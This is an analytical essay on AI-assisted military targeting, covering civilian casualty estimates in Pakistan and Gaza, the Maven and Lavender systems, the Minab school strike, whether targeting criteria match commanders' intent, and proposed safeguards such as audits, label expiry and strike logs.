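Reuters found from US government data that only 8 percent of the militants killed in Pakistan were of middle or senior rank (Entous, 2010, *How The White House Learned To Love The Drone*). The share was even smaller when counting only militants on a US most-wanted list. Two of those killed in 2010 were on such a list, out of 581 or more by independent estimates (Miller, 2011, *Increased Drone Strikes in Pakistan*).

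These figures describe rank, not civilian status, and mainly show how far the Bush administration had widened the range of people the CIA could attack. Heller treats the 8 percent as the only people the CIA could have identified beforehand, but the CIA might also have known the names of some foot soldiers.

Estimates of the civilian share vary tenfold:

| Basis of the estimate | Civilian share of the dead |
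|---|---|
| US intelligence: at most 30 civilians and 500 militants | Up to 6% |
| A Pakistani intelligence officer in North Waziristan | 20% |
| Reuters' count of nearly 850 dead, if only 500 were militants | 41% |
| Jeffrey Addicott, a former Army special forces lawyer: 1.5 civilians per militant | 60% |

*Drone strikes killed 500 militants* (The Express Tribune, 2010) gives the Reuters count. Subtracting the CIA's 500 militants from that count overstates the civilian share if the CIA missed some of the fighters it killed. Addicott based his estimate on military experience, not a count of the dead. The CIA counted bodies, sometimes keeping a drone overhead for hours after a strike, but former officials told Entous that it used sex as one indicator of who was a combatant and generally classed women as non-combatants. Its low civilian figure may partly reflect how it classified the men.

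### Named fighters in Gaza

In May 2025 reporters obtained totals from a classified Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. According to *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, 83 percent of the dead were civilians if the named fighters were the only fighters killed. On the same assumption, the share is 86 percent if only the certain deaths are counted.

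The database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The investigation's sources said the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. But the ministry's total may also be too low, perhaps by tens of thousands, which would raise the civilian share.

The Israeli military confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" that reply and called the figures incorrect, without saying what the correct ones were.

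Its public claims were much higher. One earlier figure, 17,000 dead fighters, was not based on a list of names and relied largely on reports from officers in the field. An intelligence source who accompanied the troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death."

Even the military's own numbers imply that most of the dead were civilians. Fabian's *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* reports that the military said before the October 2025 ceasefire that it had killed at least 22,000 fighters, and that a senior military official accepted a total of about 70,000 dead in January 2026. These figures give a civilian share of 69 percent, though the total may include some people who did not die in the fighting. The military then said the published details "do not reflect official IDF data," according to The American Israelite's *IDF official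 says 71,000 killed in Gaza war*.

### One civilian share, three different lists

A high civilian share doesn't show that an army chose the wrong people. Let *p* be the share of strikes whose intended target is a fighter, and *k* the average number of bystanders each strike kills. If every strike kills its target and all the bystanders are civilians, then

civilian share of the dead = 1 − *p* / (1 + *k*).

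Very different campaigns can then produce the same result:

| Targets who are fighters | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 83% |

The top row assumes the army makes no mistakes about its targets. Israel reportedly allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, so civilians could have made up 83 percent of the dead even if Lavender had identified every target correctly. The Gaza totals also include people no program had selected, who were killed by artillery and ground troops.

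The civilian share has also changed over time. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* estimates that civilians made up at least 60 percent of the people the army killed in 2023 and 2024, a substantially larger share from January to October 2025, and less than half after the ceasefire. The last estimate is doubtful because the newspaper counts about 420 fighters among roughly 1,000 dead. The estimate holds only if Hamas killed at least 160 of the others, and the article says only that it reportedly killed "dozens or more." But if the trend is even roughly right, the pace and type of fighting greatly affected the civilian share.

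### Strikes with no record of the software's role

Reports on individual strikes could show what software contributed, but they also contain little evidence. In October 2019, while American special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, identifies the passengers as three friends on their way home. Two of them died, and the third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

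Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that it was a threat. Without the software, the friends might have driven past unnoticed, although in another raid the same kind of alert could have saved soldiers from an ambush. More complete detection makes civilians safer only if the people who receive the alerts can recognize them as civilians.

In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped find them. A strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away. The military later acknowledged one civilian casualty and sent his family a letter of condolence.

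When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because investigators would find no indication of AI if nobody had recorded its use.

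Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to select the target. Recording that technology is feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. But a notice on an image helps investigators only if it stays attached to the file until the strike.

### The case that the tools save lives

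Officers who favor these tools say the tools help analysts notice more. General Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information could show that a suspected fighter is a farmer. In an early raid, one of Maven's algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. It could presumably detect a child in a courtyard too.

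One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The claim is partly plausible, since the strike team overlooked evidence of children two minutes before the launch. But a program that detects people would not have revealed that the strike's target, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organization or that he was carrying water. According to Kraus, a Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say such tools will save lives but "don't really specify how."

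The fall in Pakistan's civilian casualty rate as phone tracking increased is better evidence. A tribesman told Entous that residents preferred drone strikes to the realistic alternative, army operations, in which they also suffered. Officials also credited smaller missiles that operators could steer away at the last moment. But the Pakistani security expert Ikram Sehgal attributed the improvement to better intelligence from Pakistani officers. Better weapons, more informants and more phone data came at the same time, so the falling death rate can't show which of them helped.

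Others point to the precision of the weapons, but accurate weapons can still destroy civilian buildings, as the missiles that hit the school in Minab did. In the war with Iran, the United States used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. About one weapon per target suggests accurate aim and little waste, but it doesn't show whether the targets were chosen correctly.

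### A comparison that could settle it

Maven reached more than 60 sites during 2018, so for a time some units had the software and others did not. The Pentagon could estimate its effect by comparing how civilian deaths per strike changed in the two groups under the same rules of engagement. Suppose deaths per strike rose by 0.13 in a place with Maven, as they did in Somalia, and by 0.15 in a similar place with the same looser rules but no Maven. The looser rules would then explain the rise, and Maven would have prevented two civilian deaths per 100 strikes.

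This comparison would need records of which strikes used the software, and investigators who establish who died without relying on the force's own labels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, analysts would also need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without. Somalia had 217 strikes in all. The war with Iran was large enough; *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports about 6,000 targets struck in its first ten days. But if every unit there used Maven, there are no strikes without it to compare.

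A tool could reduce civilian deaths per strike but increase total civilian deaths if it led commanders to strike more often. Analysts would also have to compare the totals, over the same period and against similar enemies.

Israel could test a scoring system more directly. The sources behind the Gaza investigation say that the 47,653 names in the database come from the armed groups' own captured documents. If so, the army could count how many of the people Lavender marked in late 2023 appear in those documents, and how many listed members Lavender missed. The documents may be out of date or incomplete, and the test would be circular if the army had used them to train the program. Otherwise it would be a far stronger check than the review intelligence staff reportedly did by hand, which covered a few hundred names.

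## Has the criterion departed from commanders' intent, or carried it out?

People who agree about what happened in Minab or Gaza still disagree about whether commanders wanted the strikes that killed civilians, and even complete casualty records could not show who is right. Some think mechanical criteria led to strikes that no commander would have chosen. Others think the criteria worked as intended, and that calling the strikes errors hides a decision to accept civilian deaths. Many officers think people kept control of useful tools and made the kinds of mistakes that happen in every war.

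### Drift, policy or ordinary error

Baker argues in *Kill Chain* that the criterion has drifted from commanders' intent. Any organization that runs on formal procedure needs people who notice when a rule doesn't fit a case. But it can't admit this, because much of its authority comes from appearing to follow its rules. Staff therefore use their judgment in meetings and arguments that look like delay, and a reformer who wants speed eliminates both. The result is "a bureaucracy that runs exactly as written," even when its rules don't fit the case.

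One of Baker's examples predates Maven. During the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, Marc Garlasco ran the Pentagon's hunt for senior Iraqi leaders and recommended 50 strikes on them. The bombs were precise, but none of the strikes killed its intended target. No commander wanted that result, and Baker thinks the process moved too fast for anyone to discover the problem.

People who see the killing of civilians as policy start from what leaders knew. Common Dreams reports that seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army knows roughly how many civilians each attack is likely to kill. "Nothing happens by accident," one said. Opinio Juris notes that critics have labeled Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" because they think it makes a state policy of killing from the air more efficient. Baker also partly agrees with this camp, arguing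 that people decided to treat deliberation as delay and to start the war with Iran, and that calling the outcome an "AI problem" gives them "a place to hide."

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI that supports the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to destroying it, is different from AI that controls it. His main concern is that commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. General Votel, the former Centcom commander, favors AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people can. The IDF calls its systems "merely tools for analysts" and says commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate by what they know beforehand, not by its results. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, who leads the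 American forces fighting Iran, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Officials who attributed the Minab strike to human error in wartime took a similar view.

Deptula's distinction is useful, but a human can make the final decision without contributing anything to it. For example, B., the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, was formally in control.

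### A test for a single strike

One way to compare these views is to ask whether the responsible commander would have endorsed the strike if shown the true facts of the case beforehand, such as that a building was a school, even if they were missing from the file or recorded wrongly. If the commander would have refused, the strike departed from intent.

Whether a criterion departed from commanders' intent is a separate question from whether anyone broke the law. The law judges commanders on the information they had or could feasibly have obtained, so a strike may depart from their intent without anyone being at fault. A commander may also knowingly endorse a strike that is unlawful.

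A commander's intent can apply to the procedure as well as to each strike. Suppose a rule puts 1,000 men on a list, of whom 900 are fighters. A commander who knew the facts about the other 100 would reject every strike on them. But if told only that the rule is wrong one time in ten, the same commander might approve it, because checking every name would mean finding fewer fighters. The commander would then have accepted 100 wrongful deaths as a group without wanting any of them.

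If the criteria have drifted from commanders' intent, commanders would reject the strike and, once they understood it, the procedure. If the strike carried out a policy, they would approve it, or at least approve the procedure knowing the harm it would cause. If the strike was an ordinary error, they would reject it but defend the procedure as reasonable. Critics who see a policy and officers who see an ordinary error can therefore agree about what a commander intended and disagree only about whether the accepted risk was reasonable, which more evidence about intent would not settle.

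### Four cases

| Case | Would a commander who knew the facts have endorsed the strike? | Did commanders accept the procedure? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school at Minab | Almost certainly not | Apparently, if they bypassed warnings about old data | Whether they knew how many labels were wrong |
| A civilian whom Lavender scored as a fighter | No, under the army's stated rules | Yes, according to Abraham's sources; the IDF denies it | Who approved the error rate |
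| A junior fighter at home with his family | Probably yes | Yes, though accounts of the procedure differ | How commanders weighed each strike |
| Unknown armed men | It depends on who they were | Yes, under Bush and Obama | Who the dead were |

Baker cites an Al Jazeera investigation that called the attack at Minab likely "deliberate." Officers had apparently chosen the building the missiles hit, but this doesn't show that anyone knew it was a school. Even severe critics generally assume that commanders would have held back if they had known. Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon should have verified what the building was, and that doing so should have led it not to attack.

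The procedure at Minab is harder to excuse, because leaders had chosen to have fewer checks. In 2022 the Pentagon began a program that called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also broadened target categories and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Officials said the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm across American operations over the following year, though nobody has shown that it would have saved this school. Still, the changes made an attack on a school more likely, even though the leaders who approved them would never have approved such an attack.

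The army's rules would have prohibited a strike on a Gazan whom Lavender flagged because he had a militant's old phone. By Abraham's account, though, the army measured an error rate of about 10 percent and then authorized sweeping use of Lavender's lists. If that is right, the army accepted in advance that it would kill some people by mistake, as it would have killed this man. The IDF says an analyst must independently examine every target, in which case his death would be an ordinary failure of review.

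The answer is less clear if the man was a civil defense worker, because some officers may have counted him as an operative. Another officer might refuse the strike only to save munitions. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes an Israeli source who said, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people." Refusing for that reason would show that the strike didn't serve the commander's purpose, but not that the commander wanted to protect the man.

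Strikes on junior fighters at home are the strongest evidence that the criterion did not depart from commanders' intent. Abraham's sources say the army approved such strikes as a category, with a preset limit on civilian deaths. The IDF says commanders weighed each strike separately. On both accounts, someone with authority accepted that a fighter's family might die with him. The accounts differ over whether anyone considered the particular family and judged whether the expected harm was excessive.

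Some strikes on homes still departed from commanders' intent. When the target was out, the bomb killed people without achieving anything the army wanted. A commander who expected a handful of people in the Malaka family's house might also have refused to approve the strike if told there were 52.

A signature strike in Yemen in 2012 might have targeted a truck carrying armed men. American officials would have approved the strike if the men were on their way to attack the US embassy, and presumably refused if they were tribesmen traveling to a wedding. The White House's stated policy was to leave alone men who were fighting only the Yemeni government, but a CIA officer might have been glad to hit them. Outsiders don't know how often each of these cases occurred, and the government may not either, since it reportedly presumed that many of the unidentified men it killed were combatants.

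### Vague and divided intent

These answers assume that a commander had a definite intention. The IDF describes its purpose in Gaza as dismantling Hamas's military capabilities. An officer could serve that purpose by bombing every junior member at home, or by ignoring most of them and destroying rocket workshops. If nobody had chosen between these approaches, a commander asked about a particular strike would be deciding for the first time.

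Intent can also differ between levels of command. In Uruzgan, the ground commander wanted to let the convoy come closer before deciding, while Colonel Benton wanted to strike it in open country. Their disagreement didn't affect whether the criterion departed from their intent, because presumably neither would have attacked vehicles they knew were full of families. It would have mattered if the passengers had been a few fighters driving away from the battle.

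Presidents and commanders can also adopt a general policy without seeing what it leads to. Obama objected when he learned that the CIA didn't know whom it was killing, then let the strikes continue. It is therefore best to examine intent at each level of command separately and report any disagreement. Consulting only the most senior person may turn up a humane general statement that nobody applied, and consulting only the officer who approved the strike may miss a superior's demand for more targets.

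### What a tool makes cheap

A tool can change what commanders want by changing how much work a policy takes. If building a case against one man by hand takes 40 hours, the 300 soldiers reportedly in Israel's target factory would each need more than 600 eight-hour shifts to prepare 37,000 cases. At 20 seconds a name, they would each need about 40 minutes. That speed lets commanders seriously consider a policy of targeting every junior member, which they couldn't do if the files took two years.

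Abraham's sources say the army first decided to target the whole military wing and then needed a list, which suggests the idea didn't come from Lavender. The October 7 attack had also made Israeli leaders willing to accept things they had previously refused. Lavender made the new policy practical, and nobody can say whether commanders would have kept to it if they had needed to build each case by hand.

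The test is harder to apply when commanders' intent changes. Bombing a junior fighter at home would have departed from the army's earlier policy of bombing only senior enemy commanders at home, but a few weeks later it was what the army's commanders intended. Considering only their intent on the day of the attack would miss this change.

The war with Iran may have changed commanders' intent in a different way. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory." The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first month. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. If leaders came to treat the number of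 targets as a goal, each strike carried out their intent, but the campaign might not have served their original purpose. The war might also have gone badly for reasons unrelated to targeting.

Software could also change a commander's intent by interpreting it. The criteria discussed so far stay fixed until someone changes them. Davidovic points out that an agent built on a language model, by contrast, turns an order into its own smaller goals. Told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7," it might choose which areas to watch and which aircraft to intercept, then change those priorities when a new radar signal appears. Davidovic argues that neither the commander's intent nor the developer's might then explain the outcome.

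Human staffs do this too, and Army doctrine encourages it. But a commander can ask a staff officer why she moved the patrol, and she has trained with the people who wrote the order. An agent could keep a log of its smaller goals for commanders to inspect. Davidovic doubts that people could follow such a system in real time without another AI to interpret it.

Davidovic's minimum requirement is that human judgment be a key part of any ordinary explanation of why a target was hit. The Minab strike probably meets it, since human choices about records, warnings and speed explain most of what happened. A strike can therefore involve a lot of human judgment even though no commander would have endorsed it.

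### Preferring not to know

A commander may deliberately avoid learning facts that would require holding fire. Our test is too lenient on such a commander, because it counts the strike as a departure from intent if the commander would have refused it knowing those facts.

We can distinguish haste from avoidance by asking whether the commander would have accepted the missing information if it had been available without delay or effort. A commander who skipped a check only because it takes an hour would have accepted it, but one who wanted to be able to say "I didn't know" would not. CNN's sources said commanders at Minab bypassed the alerts for expediency, which suggests they were trying to save time. There is no public evidence that they feared what a check would reveal.

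The government's behavior after the strike looks worse. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Trump nonetheless blamed Iran at first. The military also delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials may have needed time to investigate properly, or they may have wanted to keep what they already knew from the public.

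Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Commanders who never check can keep believing that their criterion matches their intent, but if they still don't check after enough credible reports of mistakes, they are in effect accepting those mistakes.

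### A lawful target and a reason to spare him

Most of the errors so far have concerned what a target was. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a different failure, where a system correctly identifies a lawful target but misses a reason not to attack. The paper's example is the "naked soldier," an enemy caught in someone's sights while bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He is still a combatant, but some soldiers have hesitated to shoot. Wood and Rebera don't say whether killing him would be wrong, but they say that nobody could train a system on every fact that might matter, whereas a person with good judgment can notice something important without having been told to look for it.

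A missed fact may also change the man's legal status. The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, points out that facial recognition software in Gaza can establish who a man is, but not whether he is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight, for example because he is wounded or has surrendered. Attacking a man in that condition is illegal, while shooting the bather is lawful.

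One reply to Wood and Rebera is that human judgment helps only if the person can see the situation. A soldier looking through a rifle sight can see that a man is bathing, but a reviewer who has only a name and a score can't. Even people who see the situation may misread it, as the Uruzgan crew did when they mistook a child for a teenager who could fight.

Wood and Rebera also claim that if people could express this kind of judgment as rules, they would probably have programmed it into the machines already. That doesn't follow, because armies may not have tried. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Newer models can also recognize many situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A model might well detect that a man is bathing, though it might not give that fact the right weight.

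The strikes on homes in Gaza raise a bigger difficulty. A man asleep beside his children resembles the naked soldier, and his children give an attacker a much stronger reason to hesitate. By Abraham's account, officers used software to alert them when a targeted man came home because he was easiest to find there. If so, they knew the reason for sparing him and gave it little weight, and software that detected more would not have changed their decision.

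Wood and Rebera add that judgment is a limited resource that tired or overloaded commanders can exhaust. They think a commander should avoid opaque systems, whose workings users can't inspect, unless she would otherwise run out of judgment for critical decisions and has no better way to lighten her load. For example, a commander who expects an attack on several fronts might let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on other choices.

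An army could use the same reasoning to defend Lavender, saying that officers who didn't think junior militants were worth the time to verify were saving their judgment for the targets that mattered most to the army. But this reasoning would lead officers to check a wrongly scored man's case carefully only if the army also measured importance by what he stands to lose. A mistake kills him whatever rank the software gives him. Launching interceptors at missiles is a much better task to delegate, since a false alarm usually just wastes an interceptor.

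### Blaming "AI"

Wood and colleagues object that "AI" is too broad a term for useful criticism, because it covers everything from maintenance software to autonomous weapons. Blaming "AI" or "a human" is also too vague to hold anyone responsible. Baker complains that, after the Minab strike, Congress and journalists spent days discussing whether Claude had chosen the school, although the targeting ran on Maven and the error came from a much older database. Amnesty International USA objected that Anthropic's chief executive pointed to an unnamed "human" who made the final decisions, while saying he didn't know whether or how the company's software had been used.

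The more specific word "database" can mislead too. The IDF calls Lavender "simply a database," but UPI (2024) pointed out that Israel has repeatedly claimed the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets. Wood and colleagues also call Lavender "essentially a database," but they then describe it as scoring people and recommending the highest scorers for possible attack, and the same software could fit both descriptions.

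It is more informative to say what goes into a system, what comes out and what people do with the result. Wood and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that whether an army may use a system usually depends more on the context than on the system itself. At Minab, the database held an outdated label, Maven apparently presented it as current, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings. Someone who examined only one of these steps could blame the other two. The officers who set the pace of the campaign and the leaders who reduced the checks were responsible for how the steps worked together.

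## What could keep a criterion tied to its purpose?

Commanders can't tell whether a criterion still serves their purpose unless somebody checks, and the right check depends on how the criterion is failing. For example, someone should look again at a building whose label is old, and someone has to be accountable for a threshold that is slipping.

### A second source with different errors

A second source protects against mistaken identity and circular reporting only if it doesn't repeat the first source's mistakes. If software picked out a man by his phone, analysts could ask an informant who knows him, or listen to a call to learn who is using the phone.

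Suppose a list holds 900 fighters and 100 civilians, and the force strikes only people whom a second source confirms as fighters. If that source confirms 70 percent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the civilians, 630 fighters and five civilians remain. Precision rises from 90 to 99 percent, but 270 fighters are no longer targeted. If the second source relies on the same phone records as the list and wrongly confirms half of the civilians, the force still loses 270 fighters as targets, but precision rises to only 93 percent.

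The Israeli army reportedly required human sources to confirm Lavender's predictions before the war, then relaxed the rule. The United States tried red teams, groups outside the planning staff who look for other explanations of the evidence. The U.S. Army reopened its red-team school and held a six-week course in 2023, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). The Joint Special Operations Command also required training on cognitive bias before deployment. The Air Force's inspector general had found that nobody argued for an innocent explanation in the Kabul case, and both measures address that problem. The U.S. Army has since stopped paying for the red-team instructors.

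### Labels that expire

The military label on the Minab school had been wrong for about ten years. If it had expired every two years, analysts would have had to recheck the building about five times before the strike.

The Pentagon's targeting platform reportedly flagged old intelligence, but commanders could bypass the alerts. An expiry date would work better if, once it passed, the software took the target off the list until somebody had compared a new image with the label.

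Rechecking 10,000 buildings every two years, at half an hour each, would take 2,500 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time analysts. Some sites would need much longer, and a war might start while some labels were out of date. Leaving those targets alone for a day could be dangerous if one is a missile launcher but would rarely matter if it is an office block.

### A named officer for every threshold

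A daily quota can lead to a lower threshold without anyone deciding to accept weaker evidence. To prevent this, an army could let only one named commander change the threshold, the definition of a target or the number of sources required. That commander would have to record the reason, the expected error rate and an end date for the change. This might take an hour, during which the force could not strike people just below the old threshold.

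American law on autonomous weapons offers a partial precedent. A provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of waivers of that directive, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But an officer who lowers the cut-off in software that only proposes targets doesn't need such a waiver.

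Written reasons are also hard to compare if officers use words like "likely" differently. In 2022 the Pentagon told the Joint Staff to standardize its terms for levels of certainty. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the result fell short, but the Joint Staff disputed that finding.

Having to sign for a standard won't stop a commander who wants a low one, but the signature would show that the commander chose it. Outsiders have been unable to establish that about Lavender.

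### Audits on both sides of the cut-off

An audit can reveal that a program learned from wrong labels, or that it does well on average but makes many errors near the cut-off. Auditors would draw names at random, including people the program did not flag, and judge each person without seeing the score. They would need evidence the program had not used.

People below the cut-off matter because a program that finds only fighters like those already known can have high precision and still miss most of the others. They are also hard to audit because so few of them are fighters. In the invented territory of 500,000 men, a cut-off of 2.5 misses 9,260 fighters, fewer than 2 percent of the men below it. A random sample of 300 of those men would contain about six fighters, so the auditors could estimate only that the program had missed between about 3,500 and 20,000.

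They would learn more by also sampling men who score between 2 and 2.5. That band contains nearly half of the missed fighters, and 300 names drawn from it would include about 110 fighters. The wider sample is still necessary, because fighters who behave unlike the known ones may have very low scores.

If each name took an hour, 15 analysts could check both samples in a week. The audit would invade the privacy of people nobody suspects, since analysts would have to read their messages or listen to their calls.

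The Israeli check of Lavender's names came closest to such an audit, but it left out everyone who scored below the cut-off. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of targeting at US Southern Command, whose area includes the Caribbean. That evaluation may review procedures without testing a sample of actual targets.

The main objection to audits is that auditors seldom learn who was really a fighter, so they have no correct answers to compare against. They can still use their own disagreements to estimate a minimum error rate. If two auditors separately judge the same 100 names and disagree about 12, one of them must be wrong about each of those 12. Together they have made at least 12 errors in 200 judgments, an average error rate of at least 6 percent. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both auditors may have believed the same bad report.

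Information from prisoners and captured membership lists can later show whether some of the people targeted were militants. Buildings are much easier to check, since a satellite photo can show a school's playground. The objection is therefore much stronger for junior militants in a crowded city than for a school.

### Investigating deaths and logging the tools

After a strike, a force could send investigators from outside the unit that ordered it to interview witnesses. Instead of presuming that the men killed were fighters, the investigators would record their status as "unknown" until they had evidence either way. Such investigations are slow, and sometimes impossible in territory the enemy holds.

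The Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm reports after completing three of five planned test versions. The database was due on October 1, 2025. In May 2026, the commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

The Pentagon still publishes some figures on civilian deaths. It acknowledged that it killed 153 civilians in 2025, but the count excludes everyone killed in the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

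A log of which strikes used which tool would be the easiest safeguard to add, because the software could record its own version, the score it gave and who opened the file. Analysts would need this log to compare strikes made with and without Maven.

Such a log would also help lawmakers, who have had trouble finding out how the military uses these tools. After the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that even leaders of the House defense committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. The military could keep the log secret from the enemy and still open it to inspectors and congressional committees.

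### What waiting costs

Many officials see speed as the main benefit of the new tools. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress that AI had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives the military an advantage in "targeting cycles." An hour's delay could get soldiers killed if a rocket crew is about to fire, or let a commander disappear for months.

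The drawback of a further check depends on how quickly targets get away. Suppose a force has found 90 fighters and ten civilians it mistakes for fighters, and a tenth of each group leaves while analysts check again. Nine fighters and one civilian get away, and the analysts recognize seven of the remaining nine civilians. The delay has spared eight civilians and let nine fighters escape, so it is worthwhile if killing a civilian is even slightly worse than sparing a fighter. Buildings can't leave, so checking them only takes analysts' time and lets the enemy keep using them in the meantime.

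An army could reasonably exempt attacks on people who are about to kill its soldiers. But officers believed they faced such a threat in both Kabul and Uruzgan, and in Uruzgan the vehicles were driving away. Someone would therefore have to check the claim of urgency too, perhaps by asking what would happen if the force waited ten more minutes.

### The Pentagon's program and its commanders

The Pentagon's 2022 program to protect civilians, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It placed specialists in the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, according to its inspector general.

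The program had problems before the Trump administration cut it. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for the actions, often as vaguely as "combatant commands." The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, wrote in Just Security that many of the findings matched its own research from the Biden years.

In early 2025 Hegseth asked the military's top commanders whether to cut most of the civilian-protection program's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the program. Nine chose to keep it with 65 percent fewer staff. The leaders of the nuclear and cyber commands asked to keep all of it, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Army's civilian leaders wanted to abolish the program,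 calling it redundant.

The cuts went further than the commanders had recommended. The Intercept (2026) gives the figures for the center, and Defense One gives the others.

| | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| US Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people. In a memo, it warned that cuts would make its operations less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification." The warning came from the officers responsible for fighting in the Middle East, so it is good evidence that safeguards can help soldiers fight, by keeping them from wasting bombs on the wrong buildings. The whole program had cost an estimated $80 million a year.

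By April 2026 Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the proposals to end or shrink the program, and federal law still required the Pentagon to operate the center. Army Times (2026) reported that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership, "You are in violation of the law right now." The Joint Staff maintained that the military was meeting its legal requirements. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the inspector general's call for a plan to ensure compliance, but in April he proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff.

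That proposal was still pending in August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that allied countries met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians in war, and that the United States sent nobody, although it had helped found the group.

### Lawmakers and diplomats

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026, with witnesses from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, among others, according to the hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The commission can draw attention to a problem but cannot advance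 legislation.

The annual defense bill could do more. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require AI and autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and require tests against enemies who adapt. These provisions cover several of the safeguards above, but not expiry dates or audits of people below a cut-off.

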